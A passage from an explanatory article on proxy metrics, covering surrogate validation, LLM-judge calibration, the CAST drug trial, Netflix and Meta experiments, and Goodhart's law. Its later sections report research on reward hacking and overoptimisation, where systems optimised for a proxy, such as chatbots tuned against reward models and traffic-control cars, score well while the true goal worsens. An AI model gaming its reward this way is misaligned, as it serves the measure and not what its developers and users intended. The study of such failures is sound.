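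Outsiders also can't check the figures. Darmon and colleagues work at Meta and are assessing a tool they built there, and they altered the percentages and counts in their case studies to protect confidential data. They say the relative sizes and conclusions are unchanged.

### Does the relation hold in new settings?

Teams mostly want to use a proxy where they have no paired data yet, such as in next month's experiment. They can look at past experiments, compare the effect on the proxy with the effect on the target in each, and fit a line:

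effect on T = γ₀ + γ₁ × effect on P

If γ₀ is close to 0 and γ₁ is close to 1, the proxy gives about the right effect size on average. I² helps show whether the relation is stable. Darmon and colleagues consider these checks unreliable with fewer than five past settings and prefer at least ten.

The other case study used 22 past experiments, some of which tested more than one version of a change, for a total of 27 comparisons. The target was revenue minus what customers fail to pay, which isn't known for more than 60 days. The proxy was a model's immediate prediction of the target.

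The proxy failed the precision checks for individual customers, because their revenue varies enormously and is hard to predict two months ahead. But its average effects closely matched the target's. The proxy's effects explained 82 per cent of the variation in the target's effects (R² = 0.82), the slope γ₁ was 0.98, and I² was about zero. Large individual errors can cancel in an average. If a prediction is typically wrong by $100, the average over 10,000 customers is wrong by about $1, provided that the errors are independent and the change being tested does not affect them.

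The proxy also failed a check in which the team left out each comparison in turn and predicted it from the others. The predictions were off by 0.84 on average, about twice the typical standard error of 0.41. Darmon and colleagues attribute the errors to noise in the delayed outcome. The team accepted the proxy for deciding whether an effect was positive or negative, but not for measuring its size. About 300 experiments a year now use it, and teams that need an exact effect wait for the real outcome.

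Even the evidence that the proxy and the target agree on direction is weaker than it looks. They agreed in 23 of the 27 comparisons, or 85 per cent, but with so few comparisons the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 94 per cent. If 4 in 27 disagreed every year, they would disagree in about 44 of the 300 experiments. Many of those experiments might have effects close to zero, where a wrong decision does little harm, or the delayed outcome might be the misleading measure. An I² near zero is also only weak evidence of consistency across experiments, because noisy comparisons can hide real differences between them.

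### Calibrating a language-model judge

Language-model judges are well suited to these checks because developers can pay people to grade a sample of the same answers. Better instructions only partly remove the judges' biases, but developers can correct the totals if they know the judges' error rates.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening. If T is the true share of correct answers and P is the share that the judge marks correct, then

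T = (P + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. A model that answers 40 per cent of questions correctly will score 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54 per cent, and one that answers 50 per cent correctly will score 60 per cent. Both scores are too high, and the gap between the models shrinks from 10 points to 6. The formula recovers the true figures: (0.54 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.40 and (0.60 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.50.

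Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. They treated the votes as the truth, used a random tenth of them to estimate each judge's error rates, and tried to recover six models' win rates from the judge's verdicts on the rest. They repeated this 100 times with different random splits. The table shows how often they ranked all six models correctly.

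| Judge | Share of votes used for calibration | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The correction helped the two judges that ranked the models badly but hurt GPT-4.1, which already ranked them well. With few human labels, the correction added more error for GPT-4.1 than it removed, which is the effect described in Darmon and colleagues' proof. With four times as many labels, it helped GPT-4.1 too.

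Human labels might also be better used to grade the models directly. Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, and none would have given a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. By their formula, a judge that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must be correct more than about 85 per cent of the time to improve on human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to do so.

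Unlike prediction-powered inference, this correction still works when the new answers are better or worse than the labelled ones. Suppose the same judge is used, but 25 per cent of the labelled answers are correct and 50 per cent of the new ones are. The judge passes 45 per cent of the labelled answers and 60 per cent of the new ones. Prediction-powered inference gives 60 + (25 − 45) = 40 per cent, which is 10 points too low. Lee and colleagues' formula gives the correct figure, 50 per cent.

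But the formula requires the judge's error rates to stay the same, and they may change when the judge grades a different model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this using exam questions with known answers. It measured each judge by J, defined as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when it graded answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 when it graded answers from Gemma 3 12B.

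Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than the other model's, but its uncorrected score was 13 points lower. When Fiedler applied a single set of error rates to both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95 per cent interval from 19 to 49 points behind. A version of prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, and its interval, from 6 to 24 points, did not include the true figure.

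Comparing J between the two models would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the difference in J could have been due to chance. Yet in mathematics, the correction with shared error rates put Gemma behind by 9 points when the two models were practically tied. Fiedler therefore treats a large difference in J as a reason for doubt, but doesn't treat a small one as enough reason to reuse the labels.

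### When the expert label is wrong

All these methods treat the experts' verdict as the target, although it is often only a better proxy than the one being checked. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which LLM judges agreed with experts in 66 to 96 per cent of cases, with a median of 83 per cent. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83 per cent of the time but with the majority of experts only 51 per cent of the time. The judge could therefore look good or barely usable, depending on which standard was used.

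Any mistakes in the experts' labels also affect the corrected estimate. Suppose the experts in the earlier example miss a quarter of all real cases and never raise a false alarm. The corrected estimate of 7 per cent should then be 7/0.75, or about 9.3 per cent. More reviews by the same experts would make the wrong figure look more precise without correcting it. Having several experts label the same cases independently shows how often they disagree, but not what they all miss. To find scams that no reviewer recognises, a platform needs evidence from another source, such as complaints from people who have lost money.

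## Why can a proxy that tracks the target still point to the wrong decision?

Satisfied customers are more likely to stay with a company, so satisfaction (P) is a fair guide to which customers will stay (T). But a manager deciding whether to launch a feature needs to know whether a feature that raises satisfaction will also raise retention. Suppose each extra point of satisfaction adds 1 point to retention. A new feature raises satisfaction by 2 points, but it also shares customers' data with advertisers, and the loss of trust lowers retention by 3 points. The feature therefore raises P by 2 points but changes T by 2 − 3 = −1 point.

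The manager could not have seen the problem from the correlation in the customer records. More satisfied customers stay longer, both among those who have the feature and among those who don't. The decision depends on how the feature affects customers, and the correlation only describes how customers differ from one another.

A *surrogate* is a proxy that people use to infer an action's effect on the target from the action's effect on the proxy. If the two effects have opposite signs, as they do here, statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*.

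### Heart drugs that improved the proxy

Cardiology has a deadly example. After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, hospitals began watching for these beats in the late 1960s because doctors thought they might lead to fatal rhythm disturbances. Doctors then treated them for two decades without evidence that treatment helped.

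The extra beats (P) tracked deaths (T). Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that such beats are a risk factor for death after a heart attack. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them would help patients survive.

The researchers enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. They first checked that a drug suppressed the beats in each patient, and then assigned patients at random to a drug or a placebo. Everyone who received a drug in the main trial was therefore someone whose proxy the drug could improve. Journal Watch gives the final count of deaths for two of the drugs, after an average of ten months:

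| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths | 63 | 26 |
| Share who died | 8.3% | 3.5% |

The drugs raised the risk of the deaths doctors wanted to prevent. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* puts the risk of death from arrhythmia at 3.6 times the risk on placebo. The drugs must have harmed the heart in some way that a count of extra beats does not measure.

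*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide but kept testing a third drug, moricizine. That was reasonable, since the harm might have come from those two drugs rather than from suppressing the beats. According to the flecainide review, doctors have wrongly applied the result to people with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial never enrolled. A surrogate can fail for one drug and one group of patients and still work for others.

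### Prentice's condition

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test of a good surrogate. If an experiment finds no effect on the surrogate, that should be valid evidence of no effect on the target. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) sets out the condition he used to formalise this. If A is the action, the condition is

T ⊥ A | P

In words, once you know a person's P, you learn nothing more about their T from knowing whether they received the action. The feature in the first example doesn't meet this condition. Of two customers with the same satisfaction score, the one with the feature is 3 points less likely to stay than the one without it.

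*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) splits the condition into two requirements. The action must affect T only through P, and no unmeasured confounder may influence both P and T. People tend to remember the first requirement, which rules out side effects, and forget the second, which can fail even when the first holds.

For example, a streaming service might make a change that adds an hour to the weekly viewing of everyone who gets it and does nothing else. People with more free time watch more and also keep their subscriptions longer. If two people each watch ten hours a week and only one got the change, that person would have watched nine hours without it. That person probably has less free time than the other and is therefore more likely to cancel, even though the change did no harm.

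Confounding like this inflates the gain predicted from the surrogate. If people in past records who watched an extra hour were 3 percentage points more likely to stay, but the viewing itself accounted for only 1 of those points, the service will expect an extra hour of viewing to raise retention by 3 points when it will raise it by only 1.

Few actions meet both requirements, because most do several things at once. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, describes permanent changes as a particular problem. A new ranking algorithm keeps affecting users after the experiment ends, so its later effects can't all pass through what the company measured in the first week.

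The condition is also hard to verify. Analysts have to compare T between people who have the same P, with and without the action, which requires the data the surrogate was meant to replace. Even if they have T for an earlier action, the next action may have different side effects. A check can also miss a problem because it includes too few people. With a tenth as many patients, the expected number of deaths in CAST would have been about six on the drugs and three on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce.

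### Combining several early signals

A side effect that bypasses one early signal may show up in another, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several signals to predict the target, T. Analysts fit a model that predicts T from the early signals, using older records that contain both. They then run a short experiment, use the model to predict T for each participant, and estimate the action's effect on T as the difference between the two groups' average predictions.

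*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this method. First, nothing unmeasured may influence both who receives the action and how they fare, which random assignment ensures. Second, the early signals, taken together, must satisfy Prentice's condition. Third, the signals must predict T the same way in the experiment as in the older records, an assumption called *comparability*.

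Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training experiment in California that had nine years of follow-up. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on long-term average employment, with standard errors 35 per cent smaller than those from the long-term data. This estimate is more precise because it leaves out later changes in people's employment that the early data don't predict.

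That precision can mislead because the error margin covers chance but not bias from side effects or confounding, so a biased index gives a narrow range around the wrong number. Workshop participants also worried that people would stop trusting the index if a precise forecast proved wrong.

Adding signals doesn't remove confounding, which can even reverse the sign of a predicted effect. Suppose an extra hour of viewing adds 1 point to retention and finding a new favourite series adds 2. In the older records, differences in free time inflate the estimated effect of that hour to 3 points. The service then introduces autoplay, and each person watches one more hour but finds one fewer favourite. The index predicts a gain of 3 − 2 = 1 point. Retention actually changes by 1 − 2 = −1 point, even though the two signals capture all of autoplay's effects.

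Sigerson and colleagues cite a similar case from Pandora, an internet radio service. Researchers used a 21-month advertising experiment there to check a range of methods that estimate long-term effects from ordinary records. The methods were often biased and sometimes got the sign of the effect wrong.

Some proxies do estimate long-term effects well. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers waited 18 months to compare an index with the revenue a company actually earned. After the first month, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the effect. A customer-targeting policy based only on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing policy, so the choice of early signal mattered.

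### How often do early results reverse?

Most of the workshop's participants thought that reversals were rare on online platforms. Microsoft, for instance, had reported that it could not find one experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. But the participants named three kinds of change where reversals are more common: changes to the quality or relevance of content, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing experiments. These are some of the published cases that Sigerson and colleagues collect:

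| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook used fewer quality signals to rank posts | More activity after one month, with impressions up about 0.4% | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |

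In all three cases, the platform compared an early measurement of activity with a later measurement of much the same activity. People clicked on poor content for a while before they lost interest, or needed time to notice that the service had improved. A company that judged the YouTube change after three weeks might have dropped it.

It's hard to know how rare these reversals are. Participants suspected that published work overrepresents them because they make better stories. But long experiments are expensive, and companies tend to end one early if the first results look bad, so the reversals they are least likely to see are changes that start badly and turn out well.

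*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares early and later results from 200 Netflix experiments on personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 test arms in total. An index based on the first 14 days led to the same conclusion as 63 days of data about 95 per cent of the time, where the conclusion could be a significant gain, a significant loss or no clear effect.

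That figure makes the index look better than it is, because an index that always reported "no clear effect" would have agreed with about 79 per cent of the 63-day results. The figures for launches are more informative. The index picked out 65 per cent of the arms that Netflix would have launched on 63 days of data, and 79 per cent of the arms it picked also passed at 63 days. None of the other 21 per cent proved significantly harmful.

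Zhang and colleagues think the faster method is worth the missed launches. Netflix would need about 54 per cent more experiments to make up for them (1/0.65 ≈ 1.54), and shortening experiments from two months to two weeks could let it run up to 300 per cent more. Their calculation assumes that extra experiments cost little and that Netflix has enough equally good ideas to test.

The test was also fairly easy. The target was a metric's daily average over 63 days, and the index used the same metric's values on the first 14 of those days, so it already contained 22 per cent of the target's data. The result supports using an early reading of a metric in place of a later one, at least for this kind of change. It is much weaker evidence on whether clicks can stand in for retention.

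### Separating real effects from shared noise

A company that has run many experiments can look for a surrogate whose effects have matched the target's effects in the past, as Meta did with its prediction of revenue after nonpayment. But each experiment estimates both effects from the same people. If chance puts more enthusiastic users in the treatment group, that group will show more clicks and more return visits even if the change had no effect.

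Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, give a simulated example. The true effects on P and T have a correlation of only 0.2. The noise in the two estimates has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. An analyst who correlates the estimated effects will get

(1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / (1 + 2) ≈ 0.53

and will think the proxy far better than it is. The example exaggerates, but in the researchers' own data from a recommendation system, the noise in many proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the target.

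Tripuraneni and colleagues remove this distortion by estimating the noise within each experiment and subtracting it with a statistical model. A simpler method is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and compare the effect on P in one half with the effect on T in the other. The true effects are the same in both halves, but the noise is independent. Analysts can also shuffle the treatment labels, so that no true effects remain, and measure the correlation that still appears.

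Once they have the correlation r between the true effects, Tripuraneni and colleagues define the quality of a proxy as

quality = r / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true effects on P)

A proxy's quality is the correlation between the effect on the proxy P measured in an experiment and the true effect on the target T. It depends on the size of the experiment as well as on the proxy, because larger experiments have less noise. If the effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the probability that the measured effect on P has the same sign as the true effect on T is 1/2 + arcsin(quality)/π.

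Suppose a team is choosing between two proxies, return visits and clicks. In a small experiment, the noise variance is 8 times the variance of the true effects for return visits, but only 0.5 times for clicks. A large experiment with ten times as many users cuts both ratios to a tenth.

| | Return visits | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of true effects with T | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Small experiment: quality | 0.30 | 0.49 |
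| Small experiment: chance of the right sign | 60% | 66% |
| Large experiment: quality | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Large experiment: chance of the right sign | 73% | 70% |

Clicks are the better proxy in the small experiment and return visits are better in the large one, so a company that runs both kinds shouldn't use the same proxy for both.

Tripuraneni and colleagues combined three proxies, with weights that changed with the size of the experiment, and tested the combination on 307 past experiments. Its quality was 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier method with fixed weights and 0.258 for the best single proxy. By the formula above, a proxy with a quality of 0.302 gives the right sign for the effect on the target only about 60 per cent of the time, though many of the errors would involve changes that hardly affect the target.

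### Sensitive proxies and faithful ones

A proxy is *sensitive* if it often shows a statistically significant effect. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system at Google. The target was the number of daily active users. Effects on more sensitive metrics tended to correlate less with the long-term effect on the target. An early reading of the target had the highest correlation and the lowest sensitivity.

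Zito and colleagues therefore search for weighted averages of metrics that are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other weighting improves either sensitivity or the correlation without reducing the other. The search produces a set of candidates, and people choose one. The team used the chosen proxy for six months and checked it on more than 500 new experiments. It showed a significant effect 8.5 times as often as the early reading of daily users. When the long-term effect was significant, the proxy detected it 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for the early reading. The proxy never gave a significant result in the wrong direction, although the team has seen this in under 1 per cent of experiments in other analyses.

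When the team built the proxy, "long-term" meant the last week of a 30-day experiment, so the test could not have detected a reversal like Facebook's, which appeared sometime between one month and two years in. Zito and colleagues also acknowledge that their correlations may partly reflect shared noise. They advise other teams to try a larger or longer experiment before building a proxy.

Another approach is to estimate what would have happened if the company had followed the proxy, instead of measuring the correlation. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) used 123 past Netflix experiments to estimate how much the target would have gained under each of several launch rules. A new proxy did better than the existing one, so Netflix adopted it. This method is closer to the decision managers face, but it still assumes that future changes will resemble past ones. Participants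 in the workshop generally agreed that a surrogate works only for experiments like those it was learned from, and that one learned from notification changes could be very misleading about ranking changes.

### Does direction matter more than correlation?

A launch decision depends mainly on whether the effect is positive, and a high correlation doesn't guarantee the right sign. Suppose, as in the first example, that lost trust from every change a company makes lowers retention by 3 points. Three changes that raise satisfaction by 0.5, 1 and 2 points will then have net effects on retention of −2.5, −2 and −1 points. The effects on satisfaction and retention are perfectly correlated, but a company that relied on satisfaction would launch all three changes even though each one lowers retention.

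In *PROXIMA*, Amudala (2026) bases a method for scoring proxies on this point. The score combines the correlation between effects on P and effects on T, the share of experiments in which the two effects have the same sign, and a "fragility" rate. This is the share of user groups in which the effect on P has the opposite sign to the overall effect on T. In one of his two datasets, effects on a proxy had a correlation of only 0.42 with effects on the target, but the two had the same sign in all 50 experiments. Amudala concludes that agreement in direction matters more than the size of the correlation.

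The principle is sound, but Amudala's experiments hardly test it. He did not have real experiments to use, so he simulated 80. Fifty are random slices of a single advertising trial, and the other 30 all compare personalised recommendations with random ones. They cover only two treatments, and both nearly always helped. Someone who knew T perfectly would have launched all 50 in the first set and 29 of the 30 in the second. Launching everything would therefore have scored 100 per cent on the first set and 97 per cent on the second, the same as his best proxies.

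The correlation of 0.42 is also uninformative. Every slice of the advertising trial has the same true effect, so the differences between slices are due to chance, and the correlation mostly measures shared noise. Choosing a proxy by correlation alone also led to the same proxy and the same decisions. Amudala measures decision quality by how often the signs agree, so agreement in direction was bound to come out as the main cause of good decisions.

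The fragility rate is a useful reason to look at groups separately, but it can mislead because it compares the proxy in each group with the target's effect on everyone. If a change helps most users but harms the heaviest ones, a proxy that correctly falls among the heaviest users will count as fragile.

### Weighing the proxy against the target

Sometimes a team can measure the target by the end of the experiment, but the effect is too small to see clearly. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes using both measurements:

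blended effect = a × effect on P + (1 − a) × effect on T

Chou chooses the weight a, between 0 and 1, to maximise the expected gain in T from launching every change whose blended effect is significantly positive. The weight on the proxy should rise with the correlation between true effects on P and T, and fall as the experiment grows, because a large experiment can measure T well enough without the proxy.

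In Chou's main simulation, where that correlation is 0.8, his formula gives the proxy a weight of about 93 per cent with 1,000 users in each arm, 37 per cent with 5,000 and 11 per cent with 20,000. With a correlation of 0.4, the weight for 5,000 users would be only about 9 per cent. These weights depend on the units. Effects on P are typically ten times as large as effects on T in the simulation, so even a weight of 11 per cent gives the proxy considerable influence.

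The simulation also shows why a bigger experiment can make a proxy more dangerous. Some changes that have no effect on T still move P, and a larger experiment detects that movement more reliably. With Chou's settings, a team that relies only on the proxy will launch about 28 per cent of all changes that have no effect on T when each arm has 1,000 users, and about 45 per cent when each has 20,000. A team that tests T directly will launch 5 per cent at either size.

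Chou applied the method to 15 experiments at Netflix, with 50 treatment arms. The target was plays and the proxy was clicks, which were about six times as sensitive. Below about 2 million users in each arm, the formula put all the weight on clicks. At 5 million, the typical size, it gave clicks 52 per cent and plays 48 per cent, and at 25 million it gave plays about 90 per cent. At every size, the blend had the highest expected return and clicks alone did better than plays alone. A proxy can therefore be a better guide than the target, even when the target arrives on time, if the target is noisy enough.

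Those returns come from a model fitted to the same 15 experiments, so they are forecasts, not results from later launches. Blending also requires some measurement of T during the experiment, so it can't be used when T takes years to arrive. The workshop's participants agreed that a company can't validate a surrogate in that case without running at least some experiments for that long. They thought the company would learn a great deal from even one or two.

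## What happens when a system is optimised for the proxy?

A manager deciding on a launch consults the proxy once, but a training process or a workforce paid by results optimises for it repeatedly, which can break its link to the target. This is Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. "Target" here means something people aim at, so in the terms used so far, P stops being a good proxy for T once P becomes an objective. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975.

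*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes a bounty on rats. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid for dead rats, and later for tails alone because the corpses were piling up. Residents brought in thousands of tails. Soon people noticed live rats without tails, perhaps spared so that they could breed, and some residents farmed rats for the money. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

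### Why the unmeasured features lose out

Neth explains the mechanism with a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). Suppose that T = x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Neither can fall below zero, and resources are limited:

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each extra unit of x or y therefore takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best use of the resources is x = y ≈ 3.32, which gives T ≈ 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so people maximise P = x. The table shows one path they might take from x = 3, y = 3.

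| x (the proxy) | y | T = x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first there are spare resources, so x rises while y stays the same. Once they run out, every gain in x reduces y, and by a steadily larger amount for each unit of x. The last 0.08 of x lowers y by a whole unit. People who start at (3, 3) go from a value of 6 to 4.25. Those who start at (2, 2) also end at 4.25, which is a small gain from their initial value of 4.

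Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles on a state that maximises P, every feature that P leaves out will be at its lowest possible value. Suppose one of these features were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free resources, and spending them on a measured feature would raise P, so P could not have been at its maximum.

That doesn't yet prove harm, as the start at (2, 2) shows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a technical condition under which T eventually falls below any given level, provided that some unmeasured feature can fall low enough. Neth objects that the feature may not be able to fall that far. In the example, y stops at zero, which is why the people who started at (2, 2) don't end up worse off. The condition also excludes every case with a limit to how bad things can get, although optimisation can clearly do damage in those cases too.

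Neth replaces it with a condition he calls *Actual Balance*. Some unmeasured feature must be above its minimum today, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum must be worse than today. If both are true, maximising P will eventually leave T lower than it started. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), since no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but not at (2, 2). People can apply the same test to a real proxy. For example, a hospital could cut its readmission rate to zero by turning away every patient who came back, but it would almost certainly be worse than it is now.

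The result concerns the long run. Neth gives no rate of decline, so a manager can't use the model to predict whether T will start to fall next week or in 50 years. Many real systems stop well short of the maximum, and the model leaves out outside events and people who game the system. It is built for subset proxies, which leave out some features of T. Neth shows that the theorem about minimums also covers a proxy that shares no features with T, but he doesn't work out when a correlation between the two would persist under optimisation.

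### How much is it worth paying to measure the target?

Neth defines two measures of what a proxy costs its users:

ideal proxy loss = T at its best − T when P is at its maximum

actual proxy loss = T today − T when P is at its maximum

In the example, the ideal proxy loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. The actual proxy loss is 6 − 4.25 = 1.75 for people who start at (3, 3) and 4 − 4.25 = −0.25 for people who start at (2, 2).

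The ideal proxy loss of 2.4 is the most it is worth paying to measure T, because at any higher price maximising the proxy is better. But people can also do nothing, which can lower that limit. At a price of 1, people at (3, 3) would get 5.64 by measuring and maximising T, 4.25 by maximising P and 6 by doing nothing. For them, measurement is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.64. For people at (2, 2), doing nothing is the worst of the three choices, so the limit remains 2.4.

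Nobody can calculate these losses exactly without knowing T, but a rough estimate may be enough. If a company thinks that tuning its chatbot for the reopening rate instead of problems solved would cost it £50,000 a year in lost customers, it can easily afford a few hundred phone calls a month. It may not need to measure T fully. In the table, people who stop at (3.58, 3) get 6.58, almost the maximum, and they need to know only whether T is rising or falling to stop there. Stopping rules are based on this idea.

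### When a correlation breaks

A proxy can correlate strongly with T in the records and still lead an optimiser to the worst option. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example in which a language model gives one of three answers to a question. The proxy score is 60 per cent true quality and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature that answer C has a lot of.

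| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality (T) | Proxy score (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

P and T have a correlation of 0.88 across the answers the model normally gives. But the highest-scoring answer, C, is the worst.

Developers can optimise a model's output without retraining it by *best-of-n sampling*. The model generates n answers, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Applied to this example, the method gives these averages:

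| Answers generated (n) | Average P | Average T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 0.635 | 0.537 |

With four answers, choosing the one with the highest score mostly means choosing A over B, so quality improves. With 64, at least one C turns up about 73 per cent of the time, and C always scores highest. With 19 or more answers, users would be better off with one picked at random. The correlation of 0.88 was correct, but it applied to a set of answers in which C was rare.

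*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of *reward hacking* on this kind of change. The *base policy* is how the system behaves before anyone optimises it. A reasonable proxy correlates positively with T in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for such a proxy achieves less T than the base policy did. The correlation requirement excludes cases where someone maximises an irrelevant number, and the comparison with the base policy excludes results that are merely mediocre. By this definition, the chatbot is reward hacking at n = 64 but not at n = 16, although quality is already past its peak at n = 16. Other researchers call any decline past the peak reward hacking, but *overoptimisation* is a more specific word for it.

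Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a simulated motorway on which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the traffic. The target is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. When the self-driving cars were trained to maximise average speed, they blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely, but the drivers stuck on the ramps never completed their commutes. Human drivers rarely block a ramp, so ordinary traffic data couldn't be used to predict what happens when cars do.

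Their remedy is to penalise the system for straying from the base policy. They prove that

gain in T ≥ (1/r) × [gain in P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where r is the correlation under the base policy, and both gains are in standard deviations. The term χ² (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the behaviour has changed. To calculate it, you take each thing the new system does, divide its new frequency by its old one, average these ratios over the new behaviour and subtract 1.

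In the example with three answers, a model that always gave answer A would have χ² = 1/0.49 − 1 ≈ 1.04. Its score would rise by 0.97 standard deviations and the penalty would be 0.49, so the formula guarantees a gain in T of at least (0.97 − 0.49)/0.88 ≈ 0.55. The actual gain would be 1.0. A model that always gave answer C would have χ² = 1/0.02 − 1 = 49. Its score would rise by more (1.25), but the penalty would be 3.35, so the formula guarantees no gain, and T would fall by 2.2. A developer who maximised the score minus the penalty would choose A over C.

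Chatbot developers already use a penalty of this sort, but it is usually based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithms of the ratios and so counts a fiftyfold increase in answer C as about 3.9 instead of 49. It also usually compares only actions, not the situations they lead to. An insulin controller that gives slightly too little each time acts almost the same as a good one, but over many doses the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore apply their penalty to both actions and situations.

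They tested it in four realistic simulations. In the table, higher numbers are better.

| Average T | Base policy | Optimised for P alone | Optimised for P with the penalty | Optimised for T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

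Optimising for P alone was harmful every time. With the penalty, the systems achieved more than 80 per cent of the possible improvement in traffic and insulin dosing, but only about a tenth of it in pandemic control. This may be because the best pandemic policies are unlike the base policy, and the penalty discourages good new behaviour as well as bad.

The figures somewhat overstate how well the remedy works, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and report the one that gave the highest T, which a developer without access to T couldn't do. They also find that the method works over a fairly wide range of strengths. Their formula for setting the strength requires r, so somebody still has to collect paired data on the base policy.

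### Does quality always rise and then fall?

Developers often train a chatbot against a *reward model*, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known early measurement of the effects in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used one large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised against a small model (P), the gold score (T) rose and then fell. They fitted a curve to results for up to 1,000 samples per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data gave better gold scores.

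Gao and colleagues think T falls mainly because optimisation pushes the system towards answers that the proxy's training data didn't cover. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for example, the proxy will go on rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random error alone doesn't explain the fall. Suppose that P is T plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions with the same variance. Then T keeps rising as P rises, on average by half as much. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error does no harm, because it leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged.

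The rise and fall is only one possible pattern. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that under best-of-n sampling and some similar methods, T has at most one turning point. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Because there is at most one turning point, developers can look for the best n with a limited number of measurements of T.

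The amount of training data limits how far optimisation can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in T is at most about

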